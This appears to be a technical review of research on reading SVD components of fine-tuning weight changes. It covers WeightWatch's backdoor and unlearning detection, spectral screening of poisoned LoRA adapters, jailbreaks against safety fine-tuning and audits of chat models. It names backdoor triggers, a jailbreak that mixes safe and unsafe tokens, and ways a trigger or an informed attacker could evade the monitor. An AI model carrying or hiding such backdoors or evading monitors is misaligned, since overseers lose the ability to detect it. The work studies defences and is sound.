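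The changes often projected to words of praise or blame, such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This happened for the query, key and value matrices and for the MLP's input weights (which the paper calls keys), but not for the MLP's output weights or the attention output matrix. The appendix counts how many of four randomly sampled vectors were readable for each kind of matrix in each of three layers. For the MLP's input weights, all four were readable in the two highest layers. In the lowest layer, all four were readable for the value matrix, and three were readable for both attention queries and attention keys. In the top layer, two were readable for attention keys. None were readable in any layer for the MLP's output weights or the attention output matrix, which write to the residual stream.

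That looks like a problem for WeightWatch, which monitors only the directions that matrices write to the stream. Dar and colleagues call the pattern curious, since the unreadable matrices are the ones that add to the stream. A likely explanation is that this model was no longer learning to predict words. Its final layer was a classification head, with one vector, c₊, for positive reviews and another, c₋, for negative ones. By the formula above, training on a positive review pushes the final state along c₊ − c₋, and training on a negative review pushes it the opposite way. A new classification head normally starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect c₊ − c₋ to resemble any word.

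The reading matrices would still contain words. The error signal has opposite signs for positive and negative reviews, so the updates to these matrices add the model's states on positive reviews and subtract its states on negative ones. What all reviews share tends to cancel, which leaves the contrast in sentiment. If this explanation is right, the zeros are only weak evidence about chat models, whose training targets are words.

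The printed lists are also consistent with a few strong components. If a weight delta had only one component, every row would be a multiple of vᵀ, so all the rows would give the same pair of lists, sometimes with the two swapped. Two pairs recur in the appendix. One contrasts insults such as "crap", "idiots" and "stupid" with words like "pioneering" and "complementary". The other contrasts the language of enthusiastic reviewers ("amazing", "hilarious", "alot") with official language such as "issuance" and "regulation". An SVD of each delta would show whether these contrasts are its leading read directions. It would also give every direction a strength, which single rows do not have.

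Projecting onto the vocabulary loses much of the information that the fine-tuned layers use. Dar and colleagues took hidden states from the larger GPT-2 medium, translated them through the vocabulary and fed them to the three fine-tuned layers of the small model. Across 11 random seeds, only three combined models classified reviews clearly better than chance, with roughly 70% accuracy.

### Components of a fine-tuned image model

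Work on singular vectors instead of rows appeared the same year, but it used whole weight matrices, not weight changes. *From Weights to Concepts* cites Millidge and Black (2022) as earlier work that projected the singular vectors of language models into token space. Their title describes the decompositions of transformer weight matrices as "highly interpretable". However, the readable components of a whole matrix may have nothing to do with a fine-tune.

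*From Weights to Concepts* applies the idea to ΔW itself, in the image-and-text model CLIP. It multiplies the value and output matrices of each attention head together, which gives a single matrix that both reads from the stream and writes to it. With V and O as the old matrices, the change in this product is

(O + ΔO)(V + ΔV) − OV = O ΔV + ΔO V + ΔO ΔV.

Both sides of every component now lie in the residual stream, so an analyst can label either side. But the components now depend on the pre-trained weights as well as on the changes to them.

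The researchers fine-tuned the value and output matrices of CLIP's last four layers on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-8 LoRA adapters. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so its directions can be compared with phrases instead of single tokens. The researchers described the direction each component writes as a weighted sum of five phrases, chosen from about 1.35 million. They then asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether the five phrases were related to the training domain. It answered yes for most components, on all three datasets and with both training methods. Phrases for the top components included "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" for pets, and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" for birds.

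The names are specific enough to be convincing, but a majority of yes answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often random directions would get a yes. Picking the nearest phrases can miss a combined meaning. If the list has "apple" and "red" but no "red apple", the closest match shows only half of it. The method therefore chooses phrases one at a time, each covering what the earlier ones left unexplained. It also favours candidates that resemble those already chosen, which makes the lists easier to read but also more coherent than they would otherwise be. A coherent list is therefore not good evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

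Two experiments on the original CLIP weights give better evidence that the labels are meaningful. In both, the researchers edited components according to their labels. They first had GPT-5-mini search the 4,096 components in the last four layers for those that dealt with backgrounds or locations, and set the strengths of those components to zero. They then tested the model on photographs of birds in front of the wrong habitat.

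| Edit to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Background components removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |
| As many random components removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |

Random removals did slight harm, so the labels must have carried information about what these components do. The other experiment targeted components labelled as violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe, and was much less successful. When the model received an unsafe caption, the matching safe image appeared among the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. For unsafe images and safe captions, the rate rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. A component can evidently be labelled correctly without controlling the behaviour that its label suggests.

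CLIP's image encoder is very different from a chat model, and Dar and colleagues worked with single rows from a 117-million-parameter classifier. Neither study measures how readable the components of ΔW are in a recent language model.

### Reasons to distrust a list of words

Katz and colleagues note that projections from later layers are easier to interpret than those from earlier ones. The unembedding matrix is fitted to the residual stream after the last layer, but later layers still transform what an early layer writes. *From Weights to Concepts* reports the same trend in CLIP, though only over the last four layers, where the phrases became steadily more coherent and fitted the directions better towards the end. It adds that early layers tend to represent simpler features, which a list of concepts may have no words for. Dar and colleagues tuned only the top three layers of GPT-2, so their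 result is no evidence that lower layers can be read this way.

**Normalisation.** GPT-2's normalisation changes a vector's direction as well as its length, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Dar and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis of the weights on the grounds that it changes only the length, but this is true only of the step that divides by the length. *From Weights to Concepts* folds the learned factors into the matrices that read the stream and removes the mean from the weights. Folding alters the matrix, so it has to come before the SVD. For a direction that a language model's weights write to the stream, the learned factors of the final normalisation should likewise be folded into the unembedding matrix.

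Papers tend to select readable lists to print. For the original GPT-2 weights, Dar and colleagues say they chose a few of the 384 attention heads by hand. They drew their MLP examples from the about 5% of neurons whose input and output lists shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. The fine-tuning examples are better evidence because they come from a random sample in which the failures were counted.

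A random direction also has a top 20 tokens, and the list may look coherent because related words have similar embeddings. If "wonderful" ranks first, "beautiful" will probably rank high too. A rough check is to compare a component's highest cosines with those expected by chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 base, the highest cosine between a random direction and 50,000 unrelated embeddings would be about 0.15. With 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, it would be about 0.07. Real embeddings are related to one another, so a safer test is to project random directions through the actual matrix and have someone rate these lists and the components' lists without knowing which are which. A still stricter test would use components of a fine-tune on scrambled text for comparison.

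In the lists from the IMDB experiment, fragments such as "etooth", "verning" and "iannopoulos" appear repeatedly, in different layers and different kinds of matrix, usually opposite the sentiment words. They have no obvious link to films. Perhaps they are just rare tokens with unusual embeddings, in which case they would also turn up for many random directions.

Dar and colleagues ran a chance comparison for the original GPT-2 medium. On 60 IMDB reviews, they checked how many of the top 100 tokens of a layer's output also appeared in the token lists for its most active weight vectors. The overlap was larger than with an output taken at random from elsewhere in the data, so the lists reflect, at least to some extent, what the layer computes.

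**Near-ties between singular values.** If two components have the same strength σ, then for any angle θ

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ,

where u₁′ = cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂, u₂′ = −sin θ u₁ + cos θ u₂, and the v′ follow the same rule. Any of these pairs is a valid SVD of the same matrix. When two strengths are merely close, a little noise is enough to mix the directions. An analyst may then see two lists that each blend two subjects, or different lists after retraining with another random seed. Because the long tail of a full fine-tune contains many components of similar strength, reading them one at a time makes little sense there. A first component that stands well clear of the second does not have this problem.

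### Directions that work but have no words

Some behaviours may not correspond to words. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, studied how Llama models follow instructions about format, such as writing only in capital letters, avoiding commas or adding a title. For each instruction, they ran the instruction-tuned model with and without it and averaged the difference in the residual stream to get a vector. These vectors are differences in activations, not weights, but they are in the same space as the directions that weight changes write to the residual stream.

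Adding the vectors to the residual stream of the pre-trained Llama-3.2-3B made it begin to follow the instructions, most reliably in the middle-to-late layers. Yet projecting the same vectors onto the vocabulary gave "only limited interpretability". Vectors for the tasks with the most explicit structure produced some recognisable formatting tokens, and the rest produced lists without a clear pattern. Since the vectors clearly affected behaviour, the lack of a pattern does not show that a direction is unimportant.

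In an experiment closer to weight changes, Sun and colleagues copied the weights of individual attention heads and MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned model into the pre-trained one, to see which restored the internal state linked to an instruction. For the instruction to use capital letters, many of the most effective components were neurons in early layers, and copying a group of them restored a substantial part of the behaviour. These early neurons, which start the behaviour, were harder to read than the later neurons that turn the state into output, because projecting them onto the vocabulary gave more abstract lists of words.

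They also ranked the neurons using only part of each one's weights. Rankings from the input-side weights came much closer to the full ranking than those from the down-projection. An analyst who decomposes only the matrices that write to the residual stream could therefore miss much of how instruction tuning works, even if the directions they write are readable. Labelling a component by the texts that activate it does not depend on the vocabulary and works for read directions in any space.

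## Do the leading components respond when the trained behaviour occurs?

A component that carries a behaviour should respond strongly to inputs that elicit the behaviour and only weakly to others. An analyst can test this by running both kinds of text through the model and measuring how strongly each aligns with the component's directions. The test doesn't depend on finding readable words. In most experiments, the relevant inputs stand out along the top directions of a weight change. It is less certain that the component that responds most strongly is the one producing the behaviour.

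### Refusals in a very small model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied why jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. To control the data completely, they trained a transformer with about three million parameters on an artificial language. Each input has two task tokens, which represent verbs such as "design", and a string of 15 to 25 text tokens, which represent objects such as "bicycle" or "bomb". The model learns to apply the tasks to the string. Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of task and text, just as designing a bomb is dangerous but asking about the history of bombs is not.

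Safety fine-tuning then taught the model to answer every unsafe request with the same "null" token. Jain and colleagues compared supervised training on the preferred answers, DPO, and a form of unlearning that also penalises the unwanted answers.

They decomposed the change in the MLP input matrix and computed the response of each of the 15 strongest components as σ(v·a), where a is the matrix's input at the last text token, scaled to length one. In the last of the model's six blocks, responses were close to zero for safe requests and clearly larger for unsafe ones. The contrast was sharper for DPO than for supervised training, and at the higher of two learning rates.

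One type of jailbreak, which mixed safe and unsafe text tokens, got past the DPO model 97.2% of the time at the higher learning rate. On these inputs, the components responded about as weakly as they did on safe requests. The components' responses therefore tracked what the model did rather than whether the request was unsafe.

This is still a correlation, but Jain and colleagues also intervened by adding αΔW to the old weights for various values of α. With α above 1, the supervised model resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe requests. This is good evidence that the weight change causes the refusals, but scaling ΔW strengthens all its components together, so it can't show that the leading ones are responsible.

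Training a model to give the same answer to every unsafe request is also very narrow, which favours a strong first component. Jain and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and found that safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models' activations. But the weight difference between a pre-trained model and its chat version reflects everything the model learned in chat training, not just refusals.

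### How WeightWatch decides that an input is unusual

Zhong and Raghunathan cite the work of Jain and colleagues as an inspiration for WeightWatch. Jain and colleagues compared a component's read direction with the matrix's input, while WeightWatch compares the component's write direction with the residual stream. The WeightWatch comparison is a less direct test of whether the component was active.

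After each layer, the monitor works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of the layer's 40 directions, 20 from the attention output matrix and 20 from the down-projection.
2. For each direction, find the smallest and largest similarity in the text.
3. Flag the text if either value lies outside the range seen so far by more than 0.01.
4. Widen the range to include the new values.

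The monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's, and it skips the last three layers. For Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, this leaves 40 directions in each of 29 layers, or 1,160 in total. The monitor doesn't need an example of the trigger. However, it may catch a trigger only once, because the fourth step widens the range and a second use will probably fall inside it.

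The false-positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose that n − 1 ordinary texts have set the range for one direction, and that another ordinary text arrives from the same source. Each of the n texts is equally likely to have the largest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with a probability of at most 1/n. The same holds for the minimum, which gives at most 2/n for leaving the range at either end. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so for t directions

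P(false positive) ≤ 2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on 90% of 50,000 conversations and measured false positives on the rest. With t = 1,160 and n = 45,000, the bound is 5.2%, or 10.3% if the user and assistant ranges count separately. The measured rates were below 1%. One likely reason is that an odd text tends to fall outside several ranges at once, while the bound is the sum of the probabilities for each range, which counts such a text several times. The tolerance of 0.01 also keeps small excursions from being flagged.

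The bound assumes that the traffic doesn't change, so it could fail if users suddenly took up a new topic. It also doesn't measure detection, since 1,160 random directions would satisfy it equally well. Only the flag rates on triggered inputs can show whether the singular vectors detect the trained behaviour better than random directions do.

### Detection of backdoors

The test models were versions of Llama-2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Five were LoRA adapters built with BackdoorLLM, a public toolkit. Zhong and Raghunathan produced others by full fine-tuning. The remaining five came from a public competition whose organisers poisoned the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The calibration set combined real chatbot conversations from WildChat with synthetic ones from UltraChat.

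The first rate in the table is the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model wrote anything, and the second is the share it had flagged by the end of the answer. The last column gives false positives on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives, conversations | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
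| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
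| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The monitor flagged only two-thirds of completions for one LoRA model, compared with 93 to 100% for the others. Any one of the triggers "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" was enough to set off this model's trained behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the calibration conversations mentioned 2024 and OpenAI so often that the monitor's normal range already included the effect of these triggers.

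To test whether common words were the explanation, Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the adapter with three rare words, and they describe the result as much better. The share of prompts flagged nearly doubled, to 52.53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only to 69.70%, so common words can be only part of the explanation. The new adapter was also somewhat incoherent, which they link to the toolkit's training data, so this isn't a clean test.

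An earlier version of the paper reported much lower rates for full fine-tuning because Zhong and Raghunathan had also used the toolkit's small and uneven dataset for those models, which then produced incoherent text. In that version, the monitor flagged 99% of completions for the one-word trigger, but only 56% when the trigger was a combination of words and 73% when any of several words would do. For the current version, they created new data from 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger. An ordinary small model, Gemma 3 4B, generated the normal answers, and a copy of it with its refusals disabled generated the triggered ones. The improvement therefore came from better-made backdoors, and the rates in the table may not hold for poorly made ones. The paper's introduction still gives a range of 44–100%, which appears to date from the earlier version.

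Each row for full fine-tuning averages 15 checkpoints, but these come from only three models, saved every 100 steps up to step 500. The backdoors matured at around step 250. All the misses occurred at steps 100 and 200 in the models with alternative triggers. From step 300 onwards, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt in all nine models.

The early checkpoints of the other six models are harder to interpret, because the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100, well before the backdoor had matured. Training may have encoded the trigger in the leading directions before it changed the model's answers, or the monitor may have been reacting partly to strange words such as "FloatWind", regardless of what the model had learned about them. Giving the same words to a model fine-tuned without a backdoor would help to decide between these explanations.

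### The twelfth direction of its matrix

Zhong and Raghunathan examined in detail one of the competition models, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They compared activations at the start of the answer for harmful prompts with and without the trigger, and for similarly worded harmless prompts. The direction that separated the triggered prompts was the twelfth written direction of the attention output matrix in the fifth layer.

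Eleven components of the same matrix were therefore stronger than the one that revealed the backdoor. This is not very surprising, because the base model was the pre-trained Llama-2 7B, so the weight change also includes the ordinary refusal training, which applies to far more inputs than one secret phrase does. The backdoor direction was still among the top 20 of 4,096, so it was loosely one of the leading components, but an auditor who inspected only the first component of each matrix would have missed it.

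The competition models also provide the most useful control, because Zhong and Raghunathan ran the monitor on them both with and without subtracting the base weights. The next table adds two rival methods. It shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each method flagged, with the method's false-positive rate in its heading.

| Model | WeightWatch (under 2%) | Without subtraction (about 10%) | Size of activation change (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) |
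|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.72 | 6.71 | 97.44 | 1.92 | 63.58 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96.49 | 0.32 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 100 | 41.21 | 11.50 | 31.95 | 97.76 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.39 | 51.76 | 2.88 | 26.84 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 19.81 | 7.99 | 43.45 |

For models 1, 3 and 4, the same monitor on the same prompts worked far better with directions from ΔW than with directions from the full weights, even though the full-weight version raised many more false alarms. Model 1's trigger is an unusual string, "GalatheaOrnata", yet the monitor rarely detected it with the full-weight directions. Evidently, an unusual string does not push activations out of range along just any set of directions. This is the best evidence in the paper that the leading directions of a weight change are specifically connected to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

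Models 2 and 5 (model 5 is the one from the case study) suggest the opposite. The full weights were enough for these two models, so the trigger must have disturbed the stream along directions that nobody had chosen for their relation to the fine-tune. A flag along a particular direction is therefore weak evidence that this component implements the backdoor, even if it cleanly separates triggered from untriggered prompts.

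The third method in the table runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and measures the distance between their activations in a middle layer, regardless of direction. Refusal training also moves the activations, and the method cannot distinguish that movement from the effect of the backdoor. It flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger. WeightWatch's false-positive rates in the main table come from ordinary conversations and exam questions, so they don't show how often it would flag harmful prompts without a trigger.

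BEAT, an existing defence, attaches the suspect input to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. It performed poorly partly because this test was harder than the one its developers used, which measured false positives on 100 short prompts. In the broader traffic, an innocent instruction to summarise the text above can also stop a refusal, because the model summarises the harmful request.

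Analysing the activations without the weights required examples of the attack. Zhong and Raghunathan tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. On their test prompts, it separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones when the sample contained enough triggered prompts, but not when it contained only three. In real conversations, it failed even with 100 triggered prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones.

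### Detection of erased topics

Unlearning trains a model to stop using some body of knowledge. This gives the monitor a vaguer target than a backdoor trigger, which is a fixed string, because questions about the erased topic can take any form. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three unlearned models. For each, they calibrated the monitor on about 30,000 UltraChat conversations, after removing those related to the erased content.

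| Model | Target of the training | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | The Harry Potter books | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and computer security | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful requests | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% |

The second and third models often answer questions about the erased content with nonsense, which might trigger any monitor. But most of the flags came before the model had written anything, so the nonsense can't explain those flags. Nearly two-thirds of the questions put to Zephyr-RMU raised no flag, so the absence of a flag is poor evidence that a question lies outside the erased topic.

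Removing related conversations from the calibration set makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Ordinary users ask about Harry Potter, and after a few such conversations the normal range would probably include the topic. The monitor is therefore better suited to rare behaviours than to common ones.

The flagged directions varied in rank. Zhong and Raghunathan give one example each for WHP and Zephyr-RMU in which they also used the flagged directions to change the model's answer. These directions ranked first and eleventh in their matrices in the WHP example, and second, third and thirteenth in the Zephyr-RMU example.

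WeightWatch needs the base model's weights, which are not always available. Zhong and Raghunathan also concede that it is not robust against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might try to keep the backdoor out of the 20 strongest directions of every matrix.

### Screening adapters by the shape of their spectrum

WeightWatch can expose a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. The operators of a site that hosts thousands of adapters would prefer to screen them before anyone runs them. Several groups have tried to do this using little more than the singular values.

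*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, a paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, reports a test on 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. The method measures how concentrated an adapter's singular values are, their entropy and the shape of the distribution, and flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. It reached 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for labelling every adapter clean, and had a false positive rate under 2%.

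Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) get even better results with a revised version in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They compute five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the sum of all the singular values, the entropy of the singular values, the Frobenius norm, and the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted the regression to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind, all of which it classified correctly.

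The test adapters contained the same two kinds of backdoor as the training set, with the triggers "cf" and "Important update:". The most informative measure varied between models. Kurtosis alone was almost enough to detect the backdoors for Llama, while entropy was the best single measure for Gemma and the largest singular value's share was the best for Qwen. The size of the update was the least informative measure in all three. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple measures of size perfectly separated its backdoored adapters from its clean ones. It used a different set of adapters, so there may be no single spectral signature of a backdoor.

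Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested whether such detectors recognise attacks absent from their training data. Their detector computes 16 numbers from the singular values of each attention head's update, for the query and value matrices in every layer, and also feeds them to a logistic regression. They compared it with the workshop detector and with *PEFTGuard* (2024), which trains a neural network on the raw adapter weights. The adapters came from the collection of 13,300 that accompanies *PEFTGuard*.

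In one experiment, each detector was trained on one of four attacks against a news-classification task, then tested on all four. The score was the probability that the detector would rank a backdoored adapter above a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard scored at least 0.99 on the attack they were trained on. On the other attacks, Z-PEFT scored between 0.60 and 0.996 and averaged 0.87, while PEFTGuard averaged 0.82. The workshop detector scored between about 0.37 and 0.64, even on attacks it was trained on. It relies on a few numbers from a single layer. A score well below 0.5 suggests that some of the backdoored adapters differed from clean ones in the opposite direction from the one it had learned.

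Using such a score also requires a threshold. To report accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set it from the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which the operator of a real repository would not know.

These detectors can flag an adapter whose update has singular values similar to those of known backdoored ones. They cannot identify the trigger or what it makes the model do, because singular values don't describe directions. An unusual spectrum can also have harmless causes, such as the scrambled text and longer training in Altaf's experiments, so these detectors might flag an adapter that has no backdoor.

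## What do the components of released chat models reveal about their training?

An analyst can label a direction by listing the tokens closest to it, or by running many conversations through the model and looking for what those with activations furthest along the direction have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan used the second method to audit the released chat models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found some differences that look real, but the check against known training data was less convincing, and many of the labels describe little more than where a text breaks off.

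### From extreme transcripts to ten-word labels

The audit labels WeightWatch's directions in four steps:

1. Run one million transcripts through the model, each cut to at most 1,500 characters, and record the cosine similarity between every token's activation and every direction.
2. For each direction, list the 30 transcripts with the highest similarity on the assistant's tokens and the 30 with the lowest.
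3. Take every third transcript from each list, which leaves ten per end, and cut each one off at the token with the extreme value.
4. Ask a language model, GPT-5.1, to describe what the ten have in common in at most ten English words.

Each direction gets two labels, one per end, because either end could hold the trained behaviour.

The transcripts came from UltraChat (200,000) and *WildChat* (800,000), a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, says the replies in it come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A direction that responds to a refusal in WildChat is therefore responding to text that another model wrote.

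Zhong and Raghunathan then read some of the labels themselves, had another model (Gemini 3 Pro) pick out the most surprising ones, and searched all the labels for keywords based on what they found. Because they chose the topics after seeing some of the results, contrasts between models tend to look more striking than they would for topics chosen in advance.

### A trial on models with known training

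Before auditing the chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan tried a simpler version of the audit on the three unlearned models, whose training they knew. They collected the most extreme transcript at each end of every direction and searched the text for keywords. The table shows how many transcripts contained each keyword, out of about 4,500 for Qwen and 5,100 for each of the other two models.

| Word in transcript | WHP | Zephyr-RMU | Circuit Breaker | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
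|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harry potter" | 94 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "virus" | 11 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| "Midjourney" | 0 | 8 | 6 | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| "Equation" | 27 | 18 | 34 | 24 | 22 | 57 |
| "Marketing" | 85 | 91 | 73 | 81 | 39 | 84 |
| "I'm sorry" | 72 | 89 | 90 | 94 | 108 | 78 |

WHP, the model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, had 94 transcripts that mentioned Harry Potter, while no other model had more than four. An auditor who knew nothing about this model could have guessed its purpose. The evidence for Zephyr-RMU, which was trained to forget hazardous biology, is weaker but consistent with its training.

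The trial also exposed side effects. Circuit Breaker, whose training targeted harmful requests, produced garbled text when a user asked in Ukrainian how to stay safer on the internet. Zephyr-RMU also produced garbled text in response to a news article about the West Nile virus.

The bottom rows show that such counts can easily mislead. The word "marketing" is about as common for the three unlearned models, which nobody had trained specifically on marketing, as it is for OLMo and Llama. A rate of 1.4–1.8% may simply be normal for these conversations. An earlier version of the paper had named marketing as a focus of OLMo's and Llama's fine-tuning because many of their extreme transcripts concerned it. "Midjourney", a text-to-image program, does stand out, as does "Equation" for Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan warn against reading the comparison quantitatively, because they ran the unlearned models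 on far fewer prompts.

### Differences between the three chat models

Each label summarises ten transcripts instead of one, so the labels should be less noisy. The next table shows how many directions had a label containing a given keyword. The percentages imply totals of about 1,020 directions for OLMo, 1,120 for Qwen and 1,220 for Llama.

| Keyword in label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
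| Refusal | 16 (1.6%) | 64 (5.7%) | 69 (5.7%) |
| Math, algebra | 11 (1.1%) | 19 (1.7%) | 62 (5.1%) |
| Step, instruction | 19 (1.9%) | 45 (4.0%) | 60 (4.9%) |
| Translation | 37 (3.6%) | 85 (7.6%) | 24 (2.0%) |
| Poem, poetry | 1 (0.1%) | 4 (0.4%) | 18 (1.5%) |
| Politics | 0 | 6 (0.5%) | 0 |

Llama's lead in mathematics is consistent with its count for "Equation" in the raw transcripts. Qwen's lead in translation matches the lower share of English among its extreme transcripts (43%, compared with 59% for OLMo and 63% for Llama). Zhong and Raghunathan connect this with a technique, described in Qwen's technical report, for transferring skills between languages. The difference in refusals is less certain. Labels about refusals are about four times as common for Llama as for OLMo, but "I'm sorry" appears in slightly more of OLMo's extreme transcripts than Llama's.

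Very few directions have labels that mention the remaining topics. Labels mention Midjourney for three directions in OLMo, one in Llama and at least three in Qwen. They mention emoji for one direction in OLMo, two in Llama and at least three in Qwen.

Some of these labels have little to do with their keyword. One of Qwen's "political" labels describes conversations about programming, algorithms and a single historical incident, and another describes the highlighted tokens as "short everyday or political words". One of its emoji labels lists emoji together with accents and non-Latin scripts, so that direction may respond to unusual characters in general.

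### Do the models behave as the labels suggest?

To test the emoji finding, Zhong and Raghunathan had Gemini 3 Pro write 50 informal prompts that suited emoji, such as a request for a birthday message to a best friend. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. With 50 prompts per model, the gap between 50% and 26% is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's birthday message ended in a long run of the same wrapped-gift emoji.

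The prediction was a modest success. A handful of labels suggested that Qwen would use the most emoji, and it did. But the directions come from the difference between each chat model and its own base model, so comparing those two would be more relevant. Qwen's base model might already have used emoji often. The test also doesn't show that the labelled directions produce the emoji, which would require removing them and counting again.

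The other test used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The prompt asked for a solution but not for reasoning. Zhong and Raghunathan report spontaneous step-by-step reasoning, which matches the labels about steps and worked solutions. But most chat models answer mathematics questions this way, so an auditor could have predicted the result without looking at the weights.

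### The check against OLMo's training data

OLMo's developers have published its fine-tuning data, which allows a more direct test. Zhong and Raghunathan drew 3,000 examples from the supervised fine-tuning data and 3,000 from the DPO data, and had a language model judge whether each example was mainly about a given topic. The last column gives the number of directions whose labels match the topic. Some of these numbers differ slightly from the ones above because the searches used different keywords.

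| Topic | Supervised data | DPO data | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem solving | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Refusal | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

Midjourney is the method's best result here, because an auditor without access to the training data would have learned something true and unexpected about that data. Three directions were labelled "Midjourney", though only about four of the 3,000 supervised examples were about it. An exact search in the paper's earlier version found the word in 337 conversations, also about 0.1% of the supervised data, and traced them to ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users.

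Politics made up 3.74% of the supervised data and 1.74% of the DPO data, far more than Midjourney, but it appeared in none of the labels. Marketing made up 5.77% of the supervised data but had only two directions. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between the share of supervised data and the number of directions is about 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with so few topics.

Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing a model's behaviour. This is plausible, because the gradient argument of Katz and colleagues implies that training examples a model already predicts well change its weights little. A base model's training data includes a great deal of political discussion, but perhaps few requests to write prompts for an image generator. Refusals are also rare in ordinary text, and 1.13% of the data was enough to produce 16 directions.

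But the reply makes the data check very hard to fail. A topic with both data and directions counts as a success for the method, and if a topic has data but no directions, the reply implies that the data didn't change behaviour. Only a direction for a topic missing from the data would count against the method, and all nine topics occurred in both datasets. This will usually happen with broad chat datasets, because they contain a little of almost everything.

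The method can still be tested. If political data changed nothing, OLMo and its base model should respond to political conversations in much the same way, and the base model should already predict the political training examples about as well as the chat model does. A large difference on either measure would mean that the audit missed something. The same measurements on Midjourney prompts should show a clear difference.

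### What ten words leave out

Political directions may also seem to be missing simply because the labels omitted the political content. Zhong and Raghunathan give an example from Llama, the second written direction of the attention output matrix in the fifth layer. Of the ten transcripts sampled from its low end, the most extreme and the fourth most extreme in the ranking contain Chinese political texts, including an exposition of Xi Jinping Thought. The other eight cover programming in several languages, Japanese grammar, a menu request and the First World War. Without the word limit, GPT-5.1 described this mixture at length and mentioned the politics first. When limited to ten words, it wrote only that the texts stop mid-sentence at "boundary words or fragments".

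An auditor who read only the top transcript would call this direction political, but its labels don't mention politics. Neither description is clearly right, because the direction may combine several functions or respond to something else that these texts share. The political transcript breaks off inside a fixed slogan, where the next words are highly predictable. Either way, a count of zero for politics doesn't mean that no direction responds to political text.

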